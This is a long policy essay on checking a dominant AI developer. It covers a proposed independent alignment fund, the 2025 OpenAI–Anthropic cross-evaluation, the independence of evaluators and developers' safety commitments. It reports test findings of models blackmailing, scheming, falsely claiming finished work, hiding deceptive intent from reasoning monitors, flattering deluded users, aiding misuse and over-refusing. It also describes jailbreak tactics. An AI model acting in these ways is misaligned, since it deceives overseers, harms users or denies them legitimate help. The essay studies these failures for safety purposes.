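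### A fund for a dominant developer

Suppose a dominant developer pays $1 billion into an independent fund, less than 1% of what the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth in March 2026. If the fund earns a return i above inflation and spends an equal amount in each of n years, its annual budget from an endowment E is

E·i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

A $1 billion fund earning 4% a year could spend about $123 million a year if it closed after ten years, more than three times the Alignment Project's total funding. A permanent fund could spend $40 million a year. Ten years is probably the better choice, because a fallback is most useful while one company leads, and nobody knows how long that lead would last.

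The fund could give each of 12 teams $5 million a year for five years, on condition that their research would still matter if the developer's method failed. Another $30 million would pay for 50 exploratory grants, each about the size of the Alignment Project's average grant. The remaining $33 million would cover security, staff and adversarial tests. An independent panel would choose the projects. Its members could not work for the developer or hold its shares, and they would include known critics of the developer's method. The developer could object to a project only on security grounds, and an outside arbitrator would rule on the objection.

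The developer would also set aside a fixed share of its research computing and let an outside engineer inspect the usage records. Each year it would give the teams remote access to its newest model as it was before alignment training. A team could align that model by its own method, and the two sides could then compare the result with the developer's version in a test they had agreed on beforehand. If the developer's method later proved faulty, a version of nearly the same model, aligned in a different way, would already exist.

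This fund would have weaknesses that no rules could remove. Some grantees would hope for a job at the developer, as many of Anthropic's fellows presumably did. The developer could cite the fund as proof of its openness while ignoring the results. Researchers also could not get comparable models elsewhere. METR can refuse fees from the companies it evaluates, but a team working on a rival method would find it hard to refuse the developer's computers.

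### Testing a rival method without a frontier model

The most serious objection is that outsiders may be unable to test a rival method at all. A method that works on a small model may fail on one that can recognise tests or deceive its trainers, and only frontier developers have such models. OpenAI itself says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power.

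OpenAI replies that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research. The Alignment Project funds work in complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, much of which needs little computing power. Researchers can also use small models to rule out bad ideas cheaply. A method that fails on small models, or works less well with each increase in size, doesn't need an expensive test on a frontier model.

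That reply covers the early stages of research but not the last one. Remote use of the leader's unaligned model would cover the last stage for methods that start from an ordinary language model. It would not help much with an approach like Scientist AI if that needs a different kind of training from the beginning. The fund could pay for a series of increasingly large models, but a frontier training run would probably cost more than it could afford. Only the developer could fund that run, so the original contract should specify which results from the smaller models would oblige the developer to pay for it.

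## What did OpenAI and Anthropic find when they tested each other's models?

Outside researchers usually lack a frontier model to try their ideas on, but another frontier developer has one, along with safety tests it wrote for its own use. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran such tests on each other's models. OpenAI considers this the first major exercise of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

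### How the exchange worked

Each company tested the other's publicly available models through the public API. Anthropic tested OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and its general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models themselves and not products such as ChatGPT. They also shared their results with each other before publishing, to catch any misunderstanding about how to use each other's models.

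Neither company saw the other's weights, training data or unreleased models. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report later that summer.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that would answer any request. It played the user, invented a setting and tried to draw out bad behaviour over a long conversation. Another Claude model then scored the transcript. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 of 80 turns.

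Bowman and colleagues considered none of the models egregiously misaligned. They were most critical of how GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded to misuse. When standing instructions encouraged compliance, both models often gave detailed help with clearly dangerous requests, and usually the auditor only had to ask. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old retiree who feared volatility into risky investments with high fees, because the firm wanted more income. Opus 4 gave in to some of the same requests, but it helped less fully and the auditor needed more elaborate pretexts. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. o3's caution also led it to wrongly refuse harmless requests in about 4% of transcripts, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

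Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged someone who appeared to be delusional. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, usually after first suggesting that the user seek help. Although o3 generally avoided sycophancy, in one transcript it also went along with a supposed cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that her doctor was poisoning her.

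Sycophancy of this kind was already a serious concern outside the tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had confirmed his suicidal thoughts. If companies test only each other's public models, they can find such faults only after people have started using the models.

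All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more than the rest. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters when executives tried to restore priority for luxury hotels. But the auditor had put a list of press contacts where the model would find it, which Bowman and colleagues call "somewhat gratuitous". The episode shows that the model can do this, but it is almost no evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

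A separate set of hand-written scenarios gave models a chance to commit blackmail. In a version adapted for reasoning models, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had designed the original scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, yet GPT-4.1 misbehaved about as often overall as Anthropic's Sonnet models.

To its credit, Anthropic published a summary that rates its competitor's o3 and o4-mini as aligned as its own models or better. The details support that rating better for o3 than for o4-mini, which Bowman and colleagues elsewhere describe, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as worse on many measures. Even o3's advantage depended on the test. When a second auditor, built on Sonnet 4, investigated each model 50 times without a list of scenarios, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

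### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, which says that when instructions conflict, a model should put its built-in policies first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In one test, the developer's instructions contained a password, and users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. In another, users tried to talk the models out of following the developer's instructions, and both Claude models narrowly beat o3.

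That second result probably makes Claude look better than it is. Human red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude, which may have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The scoring also counted some good decisions as failures. For example, models told to speak only in verse dropped the verse to give medical advice when a user described what sounded like a life-threatening allergic reaction.

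Claude did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI disguised each of 60 prohibited requests in about 20 ways. Both Claude models scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini, and they were most vulnerable to requests rewritten in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. But OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing a tenant, and the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak.

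In another jailbreak test, the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving them the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, but they made different mistakes. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity but tended to believe users who said the tutoring rules had changed, while o3 tended to fall for the appeals and resist the false rule changes. The test was small, but it is a useful counterexample to the studies of correlated error, because each model could have caught tricks that fooled the other.

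With web browsing disabled, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and made more mistakes. In one of the two tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. If half of all attempted answers were right, a model that refused 70 out of 100 questions would give 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that never refused would give 50 of each. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. OpenAI treats the refusals as a loss of usefulness, but a hospital might well prefer them.

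OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 simulated tasks it had designed with Apollo. In one, the model faced an impossible programming job and could falsely claim to have finished it. Each model attempted each task 100 times. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning schemed more. The two companies' models differed very little overall. But OpenAI had developed nearly all the tasks to trip up its own smaller models, so Claude might have schemed more on tasks designed with Claude in mind. A model that never schemed in 100 attempts at a task could still have a true scheming rate of up to 3% on that task, at 95% confidence.

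The most valuable observation in either report may be that OpenAI's o3 usually wrote openly in its reasoning that it planned to deceive, while Opus 4's reasoning often avoided any language associated with deception, even when it was deceiving. In one task, when a supervisor asked about computing time Opus 4 had taken without permission, the model planned a reply that "minimizes direct admission". A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for stated bad intentions would catch o3 more easily than Opus 4. Anthropic needed to know this because developers and outside evaluators both rely on such monitoring.

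### How far the results can be trusted

In Anthropic's main test, Claude models played the user, scored the conversations and summarised many of them. The judge was normally not told which model it was scoring, which should limit deliberate favouritism, but a Claude judge may still fail to penalise a habit that all Claude models share. The favourable result for o3 suggests that any such bias was not overwhelming.

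The auditor worked from about 250 seed prompts, each a short description of a situation to explore. Bowman and colleagues call these prompts fairly arbitrary and warn that the scores are therefore meaningless in absolute terms, but they say clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour.

Anthropic's setup also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had designed its testing software for Claude, and it made the models write their tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they were using a tool and then stopping without using it. An automatic judge could easily misclassify that as a lie. Bowman and colleagues think these errors barely affected the results on misuse and sycophancy, but complicated those on deception and self-preservation.

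For those two, Anthropic published no scores from the main test. The test's auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly, and its judge often failed to track the results of the tested model's actions. The only alarming behavior was the blackmail that Anthropic had already reported. The exchange therefore revealed much more about whether models help criminals or flatter users than about whether they have harmful aims of their own. OpenAI's 13 tasks partly addressed the question of harmful aims, but both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes said during the tasks that the situation might be a test.

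Redwood Research argues that frontier alignment assessments are still less reliable than developers claim, partly because models probably recognise when they are being tested. A rival's test has the same weakness unless its scenarios are more convincing than the developer's own.

### What each company learned

OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models were the most robust, and it said the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. Most of the new findings concerned subjects that OpenAI's own tests emphasised less, such as whistleblowing and the quasi-spiritual language that some models drift into during very long conversations.

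Anthropic wrote that it learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results, but did not specify which ones. It later found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly improved on misuse and moderately improved on sycophancy. OpenAI reported improvements on both in GPT-5. Neither company credited the other's tests for these improvements, and both new models came out in August, within weeks of the testing.

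Neither company reported learning of a serious fault that it had not already known about. By that measure, the exchange achieved less than the UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra.

But the companies did learn about flaws in their own tests. OpenAI's grader was designed around blunt refusals, and it made more mistakes with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which often declined by steering the user towards something harmless. Anthropic's software was designed around the way Claude uses tools. A company that tests only its own models could go years without noticing such assumptions. Outside auditors could find them too, but only if they can run a developer's tests on another company's models.

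### What happened next

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after the testing but before the reports came out, and the decision became public on 1 August 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch, which Anthropic considered a violation of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that it used its access for standard benchmarking and safety work.

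Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exchange, according to Techzine. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to harmful requests, according to the same article. Safety evaluation and product development are hard to separate in practice, because both a safety team and a product team could use those comparisons. Anthropic alone decided which uses were acceptable.

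Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people for less effort. Anthropic has since donated its auditing tool Petri, which fits that preference.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* broke the news that the two companies had come close to a second exchange. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, the proposed legally binding contract would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, on condition that neither kept the data. These terms would have offered no more insight into training or unreleased models than the 2025 exchange had.

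Reports conflict on what happened to the deal. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) both described the negotiations as still in progress. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a report that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither company had announced a second exchange by early December 2026.

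Ehsan suggests two reasons why such deals are fragile, though he writes for investors and does not claim to know what happened in this case. First, a company that lets a rival query its model extensively gives that rival outputs it could use to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Second, if the rival documents a danger and the company releases the model anyway, anyone harmed can use that record in court to prove that the company knew. A company can avoid both problems by refusing the test, so Ehsan concludes that cross-testing will probably have to be compulsory to last.

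Elon Musk of xAI proposed a stronger version in July 2026 and again in September. Each developer would give its competitors access to a model before releasing it. The competitors would run their own tests, especially for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and could publish any problem the developer failed to fix. Governments would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). Musk admitted that nobody could impose the scheme on China. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", as Ehsan notes.

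OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of the three companies were discussing a new industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

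Developers have given their deepest access to organisations that do not compete with them. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI could hardly share this much with a competitor, so a rival that tests a model by agreement now sees much less than a trusted non-profit does.

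A company can also test its competitors' public models without an agreement. In 2026 Anthropic used Petri to compare an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's model ranked at or near the top on most measures. Such comparisons are cheap, but the company that runs them chooses the tests and decides whether to publish the results.

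### What a weaker developer could still test

If one company led alone, any other developer that tested its models would have weaker models of its own, but much of the 2025 testing would still have been possible. The hardest prompt in OpenAI's maths-tutor test, which fooled all but one of the seven models or settings it was tried on, was a calm request from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor. A developer could write that prompt without having a frontier model. OpenAI also developed most of its scheming tasks against smaller models, and the tasks still revealed scheming in o3 and Opus 4. A trailing developer could likewise refine scenarios on its own models and then run them on the leader's. However, one of those smaller models, o3-mini, had come out only that year, so this is evidence that tests developed on one model also work on a slightly more capable one, but not necessarily on a much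 more capable one.

Developers with weak safety results can already help write safety tests. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan introduced 12 safety tests developed with Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One of Nvidia's models was the most vulnerable in Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise over 15 attacks.

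Developers with weaker models would have more trouble testing for elaborate deception. Anthropic's auditor and judge were built on models roughly as capable as those they examined, and they still could not stage or follow the most complicated scenarios. A less capable auditor would presumably fail on simpler ones.

Comparisons would also become harder to interpret. Anthropic's scores were useful only for comparing models, so a sole leader's score would mean little without a similar model's score to compare it with. A much weaker model can look safe merely because it lacks a skill. OpenAI noticed this with Claude, which sometimes resisted harmful requests in rare languages because it did not understand them. Similarly, a trailing developer's model might never deceive anyone in a test because it isn't capable enough to try.

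A trailing developer might be a harsher critic than an equal. In 2025 each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, and both reports were polite: OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers, and both companies played down numerical rankings. A company far behind would have more to gain from embarrassing the leader and less to lose from retaliation. It would also be tempted to exaggerate, so someone neutral would need to check its evidence.

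A tester would put pressure on a developer mainly by publishing its results. The 2025 exchange did not oblige either company to fix anything, and Musk's proposal adds only the threat of making problems public. Readers worried by the results for GPT-4.1 could have switched to Sonnet 4 or o3, but customers of a single dominant developer would not have that choice.

It is also unclear why a dominant developer would agree to such an exchange. In 2025 each company let the other test its models in return for doing the same. A sole leader would learn less from testing a weaker model, while a trailing developer would have the most to gain from distilling the leader's. A promise not to keep data helps, but the leader would have to trust the tester to honour it.

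A neutral organisation could solve part of this problem by running the tests itself. Trailing developers would supply scenarios and scoring rules, and the organisation would return scores and a few selected transcripts, too few to train a model on. It would need enough staff to read the rest. OpenAI discovered that its grader was misjudging Claude only because people read the transcripts. A trailing developer that received mostly scores would have mistaken those grading errors for real failures.

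## Can invited checkers stay independent and make a developer act?

In most of the checks described so far, the developer decides whom to invite and what to change after the outsiders report. A checker who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be gentle, and even a harsh report may change nothing.

Nobody has measured how much it distorts AI evaluations when developers choose and pay their own evaluators. But companies in many industries choose and pay their own inspectors, and in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested the effect of taking that choice away.

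### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily must hire a private firm to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

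The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned a bonus.

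Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Under the new system, about 6% did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting better auditors.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably led plants to clean up only where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

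Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They think each change depended on the others. A factory could have bribed its better-paid auditor if there had been no repeat measurements, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have won more business without the lottery.

### Rating agencies that knew better

Credit rating agencies worked on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created complex securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that business interests, rather than incompetence, skewed the ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the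 two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the first had more business at stake.

Some people at the first agency had a better answer than the one their employer sold. An AI evaluator could likewise have excellent researchers and still publish a report that was too favorable to the developer.

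### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A public body could pay evaluators from a levy on developers. It could also choose among qualified teams by lottery, though not every year, because a team needs a long time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for financial auditors for the same reason. The lottery would matter even more with one dominant developer, because an evaluator rejected by that company would have no comparable client.

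The repeat measurements would only partly carry over to AI. A second team could rerun a sample of tests or reread some transcripts to check whether the first team had misreported them. But the colleges in Gujarat could measure the actual pollution, and nobody has an instrument that measures a model's aims. If both teams ran a test that the model recognised as a test, their results would match and could both be wrong. An accuracy bonus would have the same problem.

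### Who pays METR, and what it still needs

METR has removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from AI companies and even from frontier developers' employees. It relies mainly on donations, and its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept a significant amount of free use of developers' models.

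Apollo Research takes a different view of fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which argues that evaluators deserve fair payment, as in established industries. The two positions are closer than they look, because a fee need not corrupt an evaluator if somebody other than the developer controls it. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment earned nearly twice the usual price and lied much less, because the factories they audited no longer hired them or set their pay.

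Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard than taking no fees: evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial part, but the operational part is harder because METR cannot study unreleased models unless a developer gives it access.

When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they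 eventually got. But they admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their drafting and editing.

The investigators were thinking about the next investigation, and this softened their report without anyone having to threaten them. Their concern was reasonable, but readers cannot tell how much softer the report became. The investigators deserve a lot of credit for disclosing this concern, and other evaluators may feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

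A developer can also ask for limits on how embedded evaluators work. Reuters reports that the measures under negotiation in October 2026 included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring a team embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but prevent the comparisons between companies that make evaluators useful. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones, so a new evaluator must earn the trust of the company it is judging before it can report independently.

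Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two people dismissed by OpenAI said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If staff are afraid, an evaluator with a company laptop learns much less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

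### Friends, former colleagues and shared funders

A more personal criticism is that METR and Anthropic belong to the same small community. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile account that relies partly on the New York Post, points out that METR began inside an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Dario Amodei. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Many people in this community have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good.

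The blogger Kevin Bass went further and claimed that Anthropic shares donated by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR through a chain of foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient's chief executive said they had not gone to Coefficient. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Moskovitz's Good Ventures, although the list is incomplete.

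Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a better version of the argument, one that does not depend on tracing particular payments, about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Many of them share funders and board members, and staff move between them, the AI companies and the charities that pay for the work. Few people would call oil company inspectors independent if their funding came from charities funded by the oil companies' investors. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that particular people have sold their shares or changed their minds, but considers it irrelevant because the public has to trust the structure. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is similar: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

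The forum has a written standard for independence, called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Those gaps look fairly easy to close. Bak-Coleman also objects that no disclosure rule can stop an evaluator from wondering whether the company will invite it back, which is much harder to address.

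Some of these concerns have good answers. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. It also showed independence in November 2026, when it contradicted Anthropic's public account of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. The field is so small that a rule against all social ties would exclude most of the people who can do the work.

The evaluators' critics also disagree about the direction of the supposed bias. Bass suspects METR of being too kind to Anthropic. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials in the Trump administration distrusted evaluators' ties to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. An evaluator with that outlook would seem more likely to exaggerate a danger than to conceal it.

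### Honest and still wrong

Most of the dispute about METR conflates financial independence with independence of outlook. The staff of a checker with no financial link to a developer may still have read the same papers as the developer's staff, trained with the same people and come to worry about the same few scenarios. If so, the checker will report its findings honestly but miss the same problems the developer missed.

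Shared blind spots reduce the number of flaws an evaluator catches, as the earlier arithmetic shows. If a developer and an evaluator each miss one flaw in five, an evaluator whose misses are independent of the developer's catches 80% of the flaws the developer missed, but one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's catches only 40%. (The correlation is an assumption; nobody has measured it for METR and Anthropic.) Cutting every financial tie would not change this figure. To improve it, a developer would have to invite people who think differently, including some it finds irritating.

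Commercial auditors are one possible source of such people, and they are keen to help. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) proposes filling the gaps in the White House accord with minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor at the firm A-LIGN makes a similar appeal, arguing that rules protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

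Accreditation rules would bring these firms business and might shut out competitors, including small research groups, so the appeals should be read carefully. But the argument about undercutting is sound. In Gujarat, auditors sold reports for less than it cost to take the measurements, and honest firms could hardly compete.

But all of those Gujarat auditors were certified. The regulator required their teams to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, yet almost a third of their reports were false. Accreditation can show that an auditor is able to do the work, but it does little to change who hires the auditor, which was the main thing the experiment changed.

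### What developers did with the findings

Evaluators have gained much more freedom to publish since GPT-4 came out in 2023. In May 2024 METR stressed that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had not been an audit. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected those findings to affect a release. In 2025 METR could publish, but it needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By October 2026 Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's embedded team.

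Developers did not always interfere with the reports they approved. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had redacted from its report on GPT-5, including details of an assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions or the tone.

It is much harder to show that evaluators' findings changed what developers did. One of the better-documented cases is METR's review of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, which tested whether a malicious user could train the open-weight model past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI then published a model card that listed the outside recommendations it had implemented and those it had not. Other developers should copy this, because it lets readers see what the company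 refused to do. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and the review covered the method of the experiments without giving METR a say in whether to release the model.

Anthropic's changes have likewise been mostly to documents, such as the case on automated research that it revised after a review by METR (2026).

Developers sometimes dismiss evaluators' concerns. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal explained that to test responsibly whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. One frontier company replied that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws by itself.

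No public case seems to show clearly that an invited evaluator's finding was enough to stop a release. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later one, but companies normally keep improving a model before launch anyway, so Apollo's advice may not have been the reason. The clearest case of an outside finding taking a model off the market is the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, which required a government order.

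### Fines, boards and boilers

Evaluators have most often put pressure on developers by publishing their findings. This works only if someone who reads the report then does something the developer would dislike. Today, a customer could move to a rival. If one developer were dominant, customers would find it harder to switch, but they could still delay a purchase or keep the model away from sensitive work. That would hurt the developer, though less than losing them.

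A board committee is closer to the decision. Under the accord, an independent committee should receive the auditors' findings and oversee the response, so its members could not later claim they hadn't been told. But the company would choose those members through its own governance, and Anthropic's trust did not use its power to request a review of the August risk report.

Insurers have a financial reason to want strict inspections, because they pay for the accidents that a lenient inspector fails to prevent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. A boiler insurer also needs enough past explosions to set a price, and many similar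 boilers so that premiums from the sound ones cover losses from the bad ones. A single developer with a single family of models offers neither, and no insurer could cover a catastrophe. Insurance might still work for smaller harms, such as an AI agent breaking into someone's network.

Legal penalties can be strong or negligible, depending on their size. A company that cares only about money will fix a problem when

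q × F > c

where q is the chance that it faces a penalty if it does nothing, F is the size of the penalty and c is the cost of the fix. This is the reasoning behind the pollution results in Gujarat. Take the highest fine in the Illinois law, $3 million, and a 50% chance of having to pay it. The fine would then justify a fix costing up to $1.5 million. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in about 80 minutes. Delaying a major release would cost vastly more, so a fine this size could not justify a delay. A power to block the release, or the model's use inside the company, could.

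### Would a sole leader still invite critics?

The pessimistic argument is that evaluators won their present terms because developers were competing, and a dominant developer would have no rival to match. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and within days OpenAI promised them editorial independence, according to Reuters. A company with no rival could keep inviting the evaluators it found reasonable and drop the ones it found difficult, without anyone behaving dishonestly. After a few years only the lenient evaluators would remain, and they would know that the others had been dropped for being difficult.

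Anthropic's record on past commitments also gives little reason for confidence. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety measures, by the time its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main policy history on its website did not mention the change, which appeared only in a marked-up PDF. In 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes this change as buried under news of the company's dispute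 with the Pentagon.

Optimists can answer that some of the pressure on developers does not come from rivals. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. The accord followed a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents. Trump signed it weeks before an election, though he had earlier called warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax. A dominant developer would presumably attract more political attention than six competing ones. It would also have more time to act on a bad finding, because no competitor could overtake it during the delay. A company that sincerely wants its models to be safe also benefits from asking outsiders to check them, since they sometimes prompt it to find its own mistakes.

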